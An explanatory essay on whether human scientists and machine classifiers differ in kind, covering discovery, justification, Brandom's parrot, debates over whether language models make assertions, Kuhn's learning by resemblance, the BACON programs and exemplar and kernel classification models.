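# Human and Machine Classifiers: Discovery, Pattern Matching, Explanation and Training Data

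## What a classifier is and what the dispute is about

A classifier is anything that assigns cases to classes. A botanist identifying a plant is a classifier, and so is a written rule for grading eggs or a computer model that has learned from examples to tell one kind of galaxy from another. Scientists and trained models both do a lot of classifying, but people tend to say that the scientist discovers while the model only matches patterns. They mean that the model puts a case in a class because it resembles earlier cases, without understanding why the members of the class belong together. Whether this contrast marks a difference in kind is a question for the philosophy of science. It is hard to answer largely because words such as "discovery", "explanation" and "justified" each have several meanings.

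### A person and a model learn the same task

In *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) gave people and neural networks the same sorting problem. A neural network is a model built from many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. The objects had to be new to both people and networks, so the researchers generated them with software that imitates embryonic growth and evolution. The software turned one starting solid into three "parents", and each parent into a hundred descendants. The descendants of each parent formed a class, and the researchers named the three classes Lauz, Puns and Eulf. Members of a class resemble one another, but the class has no sharp boundary, like many everyday classes.

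The training data consisted of 36 images, showing six objects from each of three classes, each from two angles. A person saw an image for 300 milliseconds, picked one of the three names, and then learned whether the pick was right. The correct name is called the label, and it is what a learner is taught from. The networks got the same images and labels. After each of six rounds of training, people and networks took a held-out test, which means they classified images they had never seen. There were 51 of these, and the people got no feedback on them. Some showed familiar objects from new angles, and others showed new objects. Success on such images is called generalisation.

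By the last round, people named about 75% of the unseen images correctly, where guessing would give 33%. Older network designs peaked at about 75% and newer ones at about 83%. These figures are weak evidence for ranking people against networks. The human figure leaves out five of the twelve participants, one who began above chance and four who showed no clear learning, and the networks' scores come from their best round. Both groups also had prior experience. The adults had a lifetime of looking at things, and the networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Still, on one small task, people and networks taught from the same few examples reached similar accuracy.

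The reason for holding images back is easy to see with a classifier that does nothing except memorise. Imagine a lookup table that stores the 36 training images with their labels and answers "Lauz" to everything else. Its training error, the share of training examples it gets wrong, is zero. Each test set held 17 images of each class, so the table would get 34 of the 51 wrong. What matters is the true error. If f gives the correct label for any case x, and h is the classifier, then

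error(h) = P[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn at random from the cases the classifier will meet.

Nobody has every case a classifier will face, so researchers can only estimate its overall accuracy with a held-out test. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test cases resemble future ones. To do better than a lookup table of its examples, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is a tendency to generalize from those examples in one way rather than another.

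### True, reliable, justified, known, understood

Suppose a participant says "Puns" and the object is a Puns. The verdict is true, but one guess in three would be true as well. A verdict is reliable if it comes from a process that tends to get things right over some range of conditions. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, describe a network that replaced part of a physical climate model. It did well on its test set but failed once sea-surface temperatures rose more than about 4 kelvin, beyond anything in its training data. It would be a mistake to call the network reliable or unreliable without naming the range.

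A justified belief is one held on good grounds. It can still be false, as when a doctor trusts a sound test on a rare occasion when it is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether the believer must be able to state the grounds. Reliabilists think it is enough that the belief comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. It is far from clear that a machine model believes anything, but the person who reads its output does, and one can ask whether she is justified in accepting it. Some of the philosophers whom Buijsman and Durán survey ask only for good reason to think that the program works as intended, while others also want its results to rest on established theory.

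Knowledge requires more than justified true belief. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief and decent grounds for it, but does not know the time, because the belief is true only by luck.

Understanding, a separate good, is a grasp of how the things in a domain are connected. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) distinguish it from prediction and from explanation in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*. A model may predict accurately without giving its users any understanding, while an idealisation that predicts nothing real may help them see which causes matter. How much understanding requires is disputed. Buijsman and Durán report a modest view on which knowing the connections within a domain is enough, even if those connections explain nothing. On that view, a good classification of species can add to understanding by itself. "Epistemic standing"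 is the general term for how well a verdict does on all these counts.

### Three answers to "why is it a Puns?"

The question "Why is this object a Puns?" can be answered in three different ways. A process explanation describes what led the classifier to its verdict. A participant may have gone by the shape of the lobes, for example, or a network may have responded to a certain texture. A domain explanation, which Buijsman and Durán call a "phenomenon explanation", is that the object descends from the Puns parent and that descendants keep something of the parent's form. This explanation holds whoever does the sorting, and even if nobody does. The third answer justifies the verdict by using the software's record of which object came from which parent to show that it is correct.

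Discussions of "explainability" tend to treat these as one thing, but any of them can occur without the others. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, recall a standard example from philosophy. Given the angle of the sun, you can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow. The shadow justifies the figure, but it does not explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, a falling barometer gives good reason to expect a storm but plays no part in causing it.

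A medical example discussed by the philosopher Emily Sullivan shows why the separation matters. A model sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious. A process explanation might be that the model relied on uneven borders, and agreement with biopsies would justify its verdicts. Neither would tell a doctor the biological reason cancerous moles grow uneven borders. Posner and colleagues make the same complaint about research into how models compute internally, which they say interprets the model and not the world. Sullivan is more hopeful. She thinks that not knowing a model's inner workings often does little harm, and that the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. That obstacle is small where science has already established that a mole's appearance indicates what kind of mole it is.

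Buijsman and Durán use the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The definition applies to brains as well as computers. For example, a participant who names an object after seeing it for 300 milliseconds could hardly list everything in her visual system that produced the answer.

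### Four senses of discovery

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the objects of discovery include things, events, causes and theories, and the word "discovery" can mean anything from a moment of insight to successful inquiry as a whole. People can therefore agree on everything that happened in a case and still disagree about whether it was a discovery. RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) discusses the lack of an agreed standard for what would count as a discovery by an AI.

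Four senses do most of the work in the dispute:

- **A new fact.** Someone or something finds a truth about a particular case that nobody knew before.
- **A new class.** The finding is that certain things belong together in a kind that nobody had recognised.
- **A mechanism.** The finding is what produces the phenomenon. Posner and colleagues keep the phrase "scientific discovery" for explanatory knowledge of this sort; their example is Archimedes, who did more than notice that some objects float.
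- **A creditable achievement.** The finding is to the finder's credit, because it came from ability and not from luck. Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025), in *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?*, uses the word this way and holds that such an achievement takes competence and self-reflection.

Duede and Friedman compare two human cases in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*. In 1974, farmers digging a well in Lintong County, China, struck clay fragments that turned out to belong to the Terracotta Army. The find was new and important, but most people would hesitate to credit the farmers with a scientific discovery. In 1967, Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, noticed bursts recurring at a fixed interval in the chart of a new radio telescope. She called the trace "scruff" and had no theory of it. Her supervisor Antony Hewish and others worked out that the source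 was a new kind of object, a pulsar. Bell Burnell found a fact, and with it the first member of a class, but not the mechanism. Almost everyone still credits her with the discovery, and Duede and Friedman use her case to argue that a discoverer need not be competent in the field.

Suppose the mole classifier correctly flags a cancer that every doctor had missed. It has found a new fact, but it hasn't found a mechanism or a new class, since doctors supplied the classes. The dispute is about whether the finding is the model's achievement. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, is a similar case on a far larger scale. It outputs shapes rather than classes, but it comes up constantly in the debate. It has supplied a great many facts. On mechanism, Buijsman and Durán cite two structural biologists who point out that the model learned the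 results of folding and not the physics. It can give the correct fold for a single haemoglobin chain without the heme molecule, though no such chain would exist in nature.

### How an idea arises and how it is shown to be right

A model may reach a true verdict in a way that nobody can follow. Whether that counts against the verdict depends on a distinction that the logical empiricist Hans Reichenbach drew in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Reichenbach wrote that actual thinking is vague and fluctuating and skips steps that a full argument would need, so the theory of knowledge works with a tidied substitute, a "rational reconstruction". He distinguished the way a thinker finds a theorem from the way he presents it to the public, and called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. For example, the chemist Kekulé supposedly discovered the structure of benzene in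 a dream. The story is probably apocryphal, but if it were true, the dream would belong to the context of discovery and the chemical evidence to the context of justification.

Most later writers took the distinction to separate conceiving an idea from testing it, and many added that conceiving an idea is a leap about which philosophers have nothing to say. Reichenbach's own version was more unusual. *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht, 2018) shows through close reading that his reconstruction of a scientist's thinking has to keep any logical errors in it, and that judging the result is a separate task outside both contexts. A simpler version, which Aufrecht traces to Paul Hoyningen-Huene, is enough here. It separates the question of how someone came to accept a claim from the question of whether the claim is justified.

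"Discovery" in Reichenbach's phrase means the origin of an idea, which differs from all four senses above. Not everyone has separated an idea's origin from its proof. Bacon and Newton both thought that a sound method of finding truths also helped to establish them. In 1840, William Whewell counted the "happy thought", its development and its verification as parts of a single discovery. A critic who says that a model produced an idea but did not discover it may be using the word in Whewell's sense.

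For trained classifiers, the question of where a verdict came from is not quite separate from the question of whether it is justified. A score on a held-out test is good evidence only if the test cases were absent from the training data, so anyone who wants to know whether the verdicts are justified has to know something about where they came from. If the two questions were completely separate, a strange or hidden origin, whether a dream or a few million connection strengths, would not count against a verdict.

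### What a difference in kind would require

The contrast between discovering and matching patterns marks a difference in kind only if human scientific classification has a feature that machine classification lacks and that bears on epistemic standing. Most of the many differences between people and models do not bear on it.

This test rules out features that only great scientists show on their best days, if ordinary competent science gets along without them. It also rules out abilities that the models of one particular year happened to lack, and being made of living cells, which has no evident bearing on whether a verdict is true or well grounded. A less obvious failure comes from the experiment with the Puns and the Eulf. Huber and colleagues found that people did as well on new images as on training images almost from the start, with an average gap of 0.2 percentage points, while the networks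 scored roughly 5 to 26 points lower on new images than on training images. This is a real difference in how the two learn, but it is a matter of degree, and the newer networks still finished with higher scores on unseen images than the people did. Duede and Friedman warn against mistaking the usual human route to a discovery for part of what a discovery is, and the warning applies here.

Explanation and training data are better candidates. Posner and colleagues write that current scientific models "remain predictors, not explainers". If scientists can say why a case belongs to its class and models cannot, that difference plainly affects understanding and may also affect justification. On training data, Buccella (2026), in *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?*, points out that AlphaFold depended on knowledge of protein structures that people had built up. Buijsman and Durán quote a similar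 assessment by biologists, who say the model works because the library of known structures for single protein domains is essentially complete. On this view, a model returns in rearranged form what people had already found. The obvious objection is that scientists are also taught what others have found.

There are four competing views about these candidates. Bergamaschi Ganapini and others hold that a discoverer must grasp the reasons for a finding, which a mere pattern matcher does not. A rival view, which draws on Thomas Kuhn's account of how students learn science from worked examples, is that human experts are themselves trained pattern recognisers. Reliabilists judge a classifier, human or machine, by how reliably it classifies correctly. Some philosophers think discovery belongs to the whole inquiry, including its instruments, data, people and machines, rather than to any one person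 or model.

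## The view that discovery requires grasping reasons

The view that a discoverer must grasp the reasons for a finding owes much to the example of an imaginary parrot trained to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot never makes a mistake. Wanderer notes in *Parrots* that the American philosopher Robert Brandom has asked more than once how this bird differs from a person who makes the same noise in front of the same things.

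The parrot and the person both respond reliably to red things, but the person also knows that a red thing is coloured, that it isn't green, and that anything scarlet is red. Brandom points out that the parrot makes none of these connections. He thinks of the person's knowledge as a practical skill. She doesn't have to recite any rules, as long as she can tell what follows from calling a thing red and what would lead to calling it red. On his account, having the concept means having that skill.

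Brandom took the idea from Wilfrid Sellars, whose essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* appeared in 1956. In a passage McDowell quotes in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, Sellars wrote that when we credit someone with knowledge, we place her in "the logical space of reasons", the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describe what is going on in her. We are saying that she can defend her claim.

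Brandom (2018) adds a social side to this, writing that whoever makes a claim takes responsibility for it and that other people can always ask what entitles her to it. In an example from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), someone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France also takes on the claims that France is a sovereign country and that Paris is a city in it. She can't deny either and keep her original claim.

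The mole classifier from the previous section is much like the parrot. It outputs "suspicious" for the right photographs, but it cannot treat a clean biopsy as a reason to withdraw that verdict. A dermatologist treats "suspicious" as a reason to order the biopsy, and the result can prove her wrong.

### The argument in steps

Applied to discovery, the argument runs as follows:

1. A discovery, in the sense of a creditable achievement, is knowledge that the discoverer has gained through ability.
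2. To know that a case belongs to a class, one must apply the concept of that class to it.
3. To apply a concept, one must grasp reasons. That means being able to tell what supports the verdict, what counts against it and what follows from it, and answering for the verdict when somebody challenges it.
4. A pattern matcher has a tendency to give the right label to the right cases, and nothing more.
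5. Such a tendency is not a grasp of reasons, however reliable it is. The parrot has the tendency and lacks the grasp.
6. So a pattern matcher does not make discoveries.

If the premises are true, the difference is one of kind, because greater accuracy would never turn the parrot into a speaker. The difference would also matter to epistemic standing, since someone who can't tell what counts against her verdict is badly placed to justify it.

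On this view, grasping reasons doesn't require much conscious reasoning. A participant who names an object "Puns" after seeing it for 300 milliseconds has not reasoned from evidence to the name. She still grasps reasons, at least minimally, if she understands that a Puns cannot also be a Lauz and would give up the name if she learned that the object had a different parent.

Reliabilists would reject the argument at an early step, because they think that a person can know something without being able to defend it. None of the six steps mentions machines, so a conclusion about trained models needs the further premise that they are pattern matchers in the sense of step 4. That premise could be true of a mole classifier and false of some other system. The argument also concerns only achievement, so a model could find any number of new facts without counting against it.

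### Competence, self-knowledge and a boy in Nero's palace

In *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?*, Bergamaschi Ganapini sets out two principles about the ability a discoverer needs, and Duede and Friedman quote both. Under the competence principle, a finding counts as a scientific discovery only if it is linked to, or expresses, the finder's competence in the relevant field. Duede and Friedman think a finder can satisfy this either by reaching the finding through the kind of reasoning the field recognises or by being able to explain on reflection why it matters to science. The meta-reflection principle adds that the finder should have "reflective insights of their own competence" in the field. That is, she should have some idea of how good she is at this sort of work and what the limits of her ability are.

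Her example of someone who finds something without discovering it is a Roman child who fell through a hole in the ground into the Domus Aurea, the emperor Nero's buried palace. The find was of enormous interest to archaeologists, but the child had no archaeological competence to reflect on, and his fall did not express competence of any kind.

Duede and Friedman contrast cases like this with the discovery of Tiktaalik, an animal with the fins and scales of a fish but a flat head and a mobile neck. The palaeontologists Neil Shubin, Edward Daeschler, Farish Jenkins and their teams uncovered the fossil in 2004 on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic, after years of searching. They knew which step between fish and land animals was missing from the fossil record, where rocks might preserve it, and what it should look like. They also knew what their tools could and couldn't show. Both principles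 fit this case very well.

According to Bergamaschi Ganapini, current models fail both principles, though she grants that they recognise patterns well and can generate hypotheses. Duede and Friedman report that she doubts whether the probabilities many models attach to their outputs amount to an awareness of how far to trust those outputs. She limits her conclusion to the present, writing that AI does not "yet" have the competence and self-reflection that discovery requires.

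Other writers have asked for more general abilities. Marta Halina's *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021) discussed AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. As Duede and Friedman summarise her, AlphaGo was creative within Go but could not apply its understanding to other problems, as scientific insight requires. That was a fair description of AlphaGo, but its successor AlphaZero was built to handle several games, and language models now perform across a range of subjects once regarded as exclusively human. Halina also left open how such insight is related to discovery. Michael Stuart stressed imagination in a 2019 chapter on discovery in the social sciences. Its subtitle, *Why Machine Discoverers Will Need Imagination Algorithms*, suggests that engineers might one day give machines imagination.

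In *How scientists are brought back into science*, Boon (2020) argues that a pattern in data "does not speak for itself" and that it takes a researcher to interpret it and connect it with the world. She imagines that Robert Hooke had fed his measurements of weights and stretched springs into a learning machine. The machine would have produced a function that predicts how far a spring stretches under a new weight, but nobody would have had Hooke's law or the concept of elasticity that goes with it. Boon accepts that machines can match, diagnose and find structure in data, and that these structures may point to real phenomena. She was writing in 2019, when the machines in question mostly mapped inputs to outputs. The tasks she reserved for people included asking relevant questions and seeing analogies, both of which a language model can at least attempt.

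If discovery requires some ability, then whether machines can discover depends on whether they have it, and the answer can change from one model to the next. Duede and Friedman raise this general difficulty for the view, but their more basic objection is that people have made discoveries without the abilities in question.

### What Jocelyn Bell Burnell could already do

Duede and Friedman's main example is Bell Burnell, who noticed the pulsar's signal without a theory of it. She could not tell whether it conflicted with any model in astrophysics, and she learned why it mattered only when others explained it to her. The Nobel Prize went to her supervisor, Hewish, and the controversy over her exclusion makes little sense unless she had discovered something. Duede and Friedman say that if the competence principle implies she had not, the principle is at fault. They use the same case against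 the demands for self-reflection and for general knowledge of the field.

A defender of the principles can reply that Bell Burnell's finding expressed competence in radio astronomy, even if not in the theory of stars. She had spent enough time with the telescope's output to see that this trace was unlike the rest of the sky, and she then concentrated further observations on that region. The principle as worded requires only that the finding express competence in the field.

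The reply works even better for self-reflection. Duede and Friedman write that the only reflective insight available to her may have been that she did not know what to think. But that is an insight into the limits of her own competence, and probably the most useful one she could have had. What she saw might have been interference, an equipment fault or her own mistake. More data would count for or against each explanation, so she collected more. In Sellars's terms, she was already in the space of reasons, though she had no theory.

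Duede and Friedman's own treatment of the boy in the palace gives some support to the view that discovery requires grasping reasons. They tie discovery to revealing or closing gaps in knowledge, and they say the boy made no discovery because falling through a hole at random is not a success at anything. Bell Burnell was lucky too, since Hewish could have given her patch of sky to another student. But they call her case serendipity and not mere luck because she noticed the irregularity and responded to it. That difference is hard to explain without mentioning something she was good at.

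Another defence of the principle, though a poor one, is that it applies to a "subject (or group)", and Hewish's group as a whole had all the competence needed. This defence credits the group with the discovery, but the objection started from the conviction that Bell Burnell herself made it.

The reply about her competence is sound, but it weakens the requirement for discovery. A program can flag a stretch of signal that differs from the rest and schedule more observations of the same region. Duede and Friedman suggest that a suitably programmed AI with no capacity for reflection might have done what she did. To deny that such a program can make discoveries, a defender has to point to something more, such as the judgement that this oddity, among all those on a long paper chart, deserved more telescope time. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026) asks whether machine-learning systems are already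 taking on parts of the researcher's role, and which abilities that role needs.

The pulsar case therefore shows that a discoverer need not be able to explain her finding when she makes it. She may still need to recognise that there is something to explain and know how to investigate it further. This weaker requirement is a more believable account of human discovery, and much harder to use as an argument against machine discovery.

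### Do language models meet Brandom's condition?

Unlike the parrot, which has one response and can do nothing further with it, a language model can say what follows from an object's being scarlet. It can reply that the object is red, coloured and not green. It can also give grounds for a claim, answer an objection and withdraw the claim. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) survey a field divided between those who attribute such performances to human-like capacities and those who attribute them to shallow pattern matching. They trace the dispute to older disagreements about what language and cognition are.

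Brandom's condition requires both skill with inferences and answerability, which means that the speaker takes on a commitment and others can hold her to it.

Language models do well at inference. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) examines how well they fit inferentialism, the theory that the meaning of a sentence lies in its role in reasoning. Brandom's version, "strong" inferentialism, includes the ways in which perception leads into language and language leads into action. For example, seeing a tomato can entitle someone to say "red", and a red traffic light is a reason to brake. "Hyper-inferentialism" includes only the connections among sentences. According to the paper, a model trained only on text may fit the hyper version but not Brandom's, while models that also take in images could fit Brandom's. A text-only model is thus roughly the reverse of the parrot,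 since it can make inferences about red things but can't perceive them. A model with image input has some ability to do both.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* tests how steady this skill is. A model that judges a proof to be wrong should not offer the same proof when asked to solve the problem, and the paper bases its measure of "epistemic stability" on obligations like this. Muhammad's standard in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* is that when an objection exposes a conflict between two things a speaker has said, the speaker loses her entitlement to one of them and has to repair or withdraw it. Muhammad applies it to one short answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. A single answer is too little to support a general verdict, but the standard is a good one. It is a separate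 question whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer.

Most of the resistance concerns whether models are answerable for what they say. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted. He still classes their outputs as simulations of assertion, because he distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving in accordance with one. A planet moves in accordance with the laws of motion, but it doesn't follow them and can't get them wrong. Children learn to talk among people who treat what they say as right or wrong and expect them to stand by it. Sambrotta argues that models learn which words tend to come after which, and that feedback during training only adjusts those tendencies. He therefore also rejects a proposal to treat chatbots as partway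 to making assertions, like small children who are beginning to make them. In his view, chatbots respond to a different kind of norm, a statistical one.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in reply to Gubelmann, who had appealed to Brandom in discussing the models. It argues that people can use a system within their practices of giving reasons without the system taking part in those practices, which would require experience, intentionality and accountability. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take a more severe view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, holding that words have literal meaning only given certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. If they are right, a model's "red" means no more than the parrot's, even when many correct sentences surround it.

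Other philosophers disagree. Sambrotta himself cites Simonelli's April 2026 article *Sapience without sentience*, which proposes that a system could have sapience, Brandom's word for conceptual understanding, without the conscious awareness found in animals. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) lists many authors who think that chatbots make assertions. It considers the familiar objection that asserting something involves deciding to say what one does or doesn't believe. It replies that a supporter of the models can grant this, and can even grant that models will never decide or believe anything, without giving up the argument. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton holds that the answer depends on the framework one brings to the question.

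The argument that models only reproduce statistical regularities doesn't show that they have no commitments. A description of a speaker's brain in terms of cells and firing rates wouldn't mention commitments either, and nobody concludes that she has none. On Brandom's own theory, commitments don't show up in the mechanism because they belong to relations among speakers, who keep track of what each has claimed and hold one another to it. The same explanation applies to a model's statistical workings.

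Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts this and uses it to argue against the models. He argues that to undertake a commitment, a speaker must hold a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction them, and where they bear the consequences of losing others' trust. No behaviour could prove that a model holds such a position, Fenoglio says, and greater capability would make no difference. He leaves open whether future institutions might give an artificial system such a position.

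This protects the view from any advance in AI, but it also changes the argument. The parrot example was convincing because of what the parrot can't do. If a model could do everything a competent speaker does with the word "red" and still fall short, it would lack a place among people who hold one another to account. That may be a real difference, but the argument began with a different one, between grasping reasons and matching patterns.

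### Answering for a claim and knowing one's limits

If current language models have the inferential skill but lack the social position, a defender of the view can still say that nobody has made a discovery until somebody answers for it. Scientists and theorists of science have suggested something like this to Duede and Friedman, who call it the standing principle, which requires a discoverer to have the appropriate standing to present the finding to other scientists. Duede and Friedman concede that most present AI systems would fail this requirement, but they regard the barrier as a historical accident and see few principled reasons to keep it once models are making essential contributions.

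They also suggest that a person with no standing at all could make a discovery, and they adapt the story of Ignaz Semmelweis to show it. Semmelweis found that hand-washing reduced deaths from childbed fever in a maternity ward, but the medical community of his day ostracised him, and he died in an asylum. One can easily imagine a similar discoverer who was never part of the scientific community. The example is an effective argument against requiring credentials or recognition, but a weaker one against requiring answerability. An outsider whom everyone ignores can still stand by a claim, produce the evidence and admit a mistake.

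Responsibility also has some practical value for knowledge. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes how, when a text states a claim more strongly than the evidence allows, readers take the claim as settled and build further conclusions on it, and the source of the overstatement never has to answer for those conclusions. A scientist who risks her reputation has a reason to be careful and an obligation to issue a correction. But the person who answers for a finding need not have produced it. Sambrotta observes that in ordinary chatbot use there is often no identifiable person the system could be speaking for. A scientific paper has named authors, who can check a model's verdict and take responsibility for it. This makes the verdict easier to rely on but doesn't affect whether it is true.

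Knowing one's own limits more directly affects whether a verdict is justified. The climate network described earlier failed when the sea became warmer than anything in its training data. A physicist who knew the range of that data would not have trusted the network outside it. Duede and Friedman deny that discovery requires such self-knowledge, but they agree that science needs something that serves the same purpose. When discoverers can judge and explain their own findings, other scientists don't have to spend time sorting good claims from bad.

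People vary widely in how well they know their limits, and models have some of this ability too. Fenoglio cites experiments in which language models could partly estimate what they knew and predict their own behavior, though he denies that this gives them any standing as speakers. A model that reliably declined the cases it would get wrong would satisfy much of the meta-reflection principle, whether or not anyone could hold it responsible for the cases it accepted.

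## The view that human experts are trained pattern recognisers too

Brandom's parrot learned "red" from examples and corrections, and scientists learned much of what they know the same way. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that a trained eye for resemblance is a normal part of scientific knowledge. They argue that because scientists also match patterns, pattern matching can't be what sets a model apart from them, though they don't claim that it is all scientists do.

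### Learning to tell swans from geese

Thomas Kuhn's *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* (1974) describes a small boy, Johnny, walking through a zoo with his father. Johnny can already recognise birds. His father points to one and says that it is a swan. Johnny then calls a goose a swan, and his father corrects him. Later he mistakes a duck for a goose. After a few more corrections, he can tell swans, geese and ducks apart as well as his father can.

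Nobody has given Johnny a definition of a swan, and he may be unable to say what one is. But he can point to one and tell you there must be water nearby. So even without any criteria for being a swan, he has at least a little of the inferential skill that Brandom requires.

Kuhn suggests that the afternoon changed how Johnny's brain processes what he sees. The length and curve of the neck now stand out, and other differences have faded. By the time Kuhn wrote the paper, he had begun to simulate this on a computer. The machine took in each stimulus as a string of digits and converted it into a point in a space where nearby points count as similar. If someone specified which stimuli belonged together and which apart (labelled training data, in today's terms), the machine could adjust the conversion until each class formed a cluster.

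Kuhn argues that Johnny relies on resemblance, and that a rule, even one he couldn't put into words, would be a different piece of knowledge and usually a worse one. Each bird can be pictured as a dot on a map, with the swans, geese and ducks in three separate clusters. A rule is a boundary around a cluster. If the boundary is tight, the next slightly unusual swan falls outside it and Johnny can't name it. If the boundaries are so wide that they fill the map, he loses the knowledge that there are no birds halfway between a swan and a goose. A compromise works for a while, but he may have to redraw it whenever he meets another swan, whereas resemblance handles all these cases without any redrawing.

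Physics students learn in a similar way. They often report that they understood a chapter perfectly and then couldn't do the problems at the end. According to Kuhn, the difficulty is nearly always in setting up the equations. Newton's law f = ma takes one form for a falling stone and another for a pendulum, and textbooks contain few rules for choosing between them. The student can set up the equations once she sees that the problem is like one she has already solved.

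Kuhn finds the same thing in the history of discovery. Galileo learned to see a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum. Huygens then treated a solid swinging body as a collection of Galileo's pendulums. Daniel Bernoulli worked out how fast water leaves a tank by making the flow resemble Huygens's pendulum. These likenesses are much harder to see than the likeness between two swans, and seeing them required some knowledge of mechanics. Still, recognising them was part of how all three men reached new results.

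The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge of this sort "tacit". He wrote that we can know more than we can tell, and gave the example of recognising a familiar face without being able to say how. Polanyi himself argued against treating the mind as a machine, but one can accept his observation without that conclusion. If experts often can't state the grounds for a sound verdict, then a model's inability to explain its output doesn't show that it differs in kind from them.

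### Discovery as a search for patterns

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, went further and argued in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* that scientists are problem solvers. If so, discovery needs no special theory, because it uses the same processes as solving any other problem. Simon thought that finding a law was largely a matter of searching data for a pattern, and that a computer could do it.

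From the late 1970s Simon, Pat Langley and others tried to show this with a series of programs called BACON, after Francis Bacon. The simplest program used a few rules of thumb. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it tried their product. If a quantity stayed constant, it reported that as a law. The table applies these rules to the distance D of three planets from the sun, in multiples of Earth's distance, and the time P each takes to go round it, in Earth years.

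| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states.

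People can do this as well. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary figures without saying what they measured. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close.

An obvious objection is that the program and the volunteers were both given the right two columns of numbers, whereas nobody told Kepler which quantities to compare. Theory can also help find a law. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon's *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* describes two ways for a program to arrive at Black's law, which gives the final temperature when two substances at different temperatures mix. In one, the programmers supply the expectation that the formula will be symmetrical, and in the other they supply the idea that something is conserved.

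BACON is good evidence that a mechanical search can find a regularity. It is weaker evidence about classification, because it followed rules its makers had written and learned nothing from labelled examples. Evidence that people classify by resemblance has to come from experiments on classification.

### A formula for resemblance

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed a model that makes the idea of learning from examples precise. It is called an exemplar model, because it assumes that a learner remembers individual examples and compares new cases with them. Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020), in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, give the similarity between a new case and one remembered example as

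similarity = exp(−c·d)

where d is the distance between them and c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. An example identical to the new case has a distance of 0 and a similarity of 1. The probability that the learner chooses a class is then

P(class) = summed similarity to the examples of that class ÷ summed similarity to all examples.

The full model has a further exponent that makes the answers more or less decisive.

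Suppose Johnny classifies birds by neck length alone, on a scale of 0 to 10, and that c = 1. He remembers swans at 9 and 10 and geese at 6 and 7, and he now sees a bird at 8.5. Its distances from the swans are 0.5 and 1.5, so its summed similarity to them is exp(−0.5) + exp(−1.5), or about 0.83. Its distances from the geese are 1.5 and 2.5, which gives exp(−1.5) + exp(−2.5), or about 0.31. The probability that he says "swan" is 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.31), or about 0.73. If c were 3, near neighbours would count for much more and the probability would be about 0.95.

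The main alternative to the exemplar model is the prototype model, in which the learner keeps only an average for each class. Johnny's average swan is at 9.5 and his average goose at 6.5, and with these figures the two models give the same answer. They give different answers if he also remembers an unusually long-necked goose at 8.5. In the exemplar model, that goose adds 1 to the geese's total, and the probability of "swan" drops to 0.39. In the prototype model, the average goose only moves up to about 7.2, and "swan" is still the likelier answer, at 0.58. Psychologists have argued about these models for decades, but both classify by resemblance, so the view that experts are pattern recognisers doesn't depend on which is right.

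Machine learning has a family of classifiers, known as kernel methods, that use the same kind of sum. A kernel is a function k that measures how similar two cases are, and exp(−c·d) is one example. For a new case x and training examples x₁ to xₙ, the classifier computes

f(x) = w₁k(x, x₁) + w₂k(x, x₂) + … + wₙk(x, xₙ)

where each w is a weight. Give every swan a weight of 1 and every goose a weight of −1, and Johnny's first bird scores 0.83 − 0.31 = 0.52. The score is positive, so the verdict is "swan". The exemplar model uses the same two totals but takes a ratio instead of a difference.

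In practice, training sets the weights. If nothing constrains them, a classifier with a kernel like this one can fit any set of distinct training examples perfectly, even with random labels. Engineers guard against this by penalising large weights. A person who learns by remembering examples presumably needs some similar restraint.

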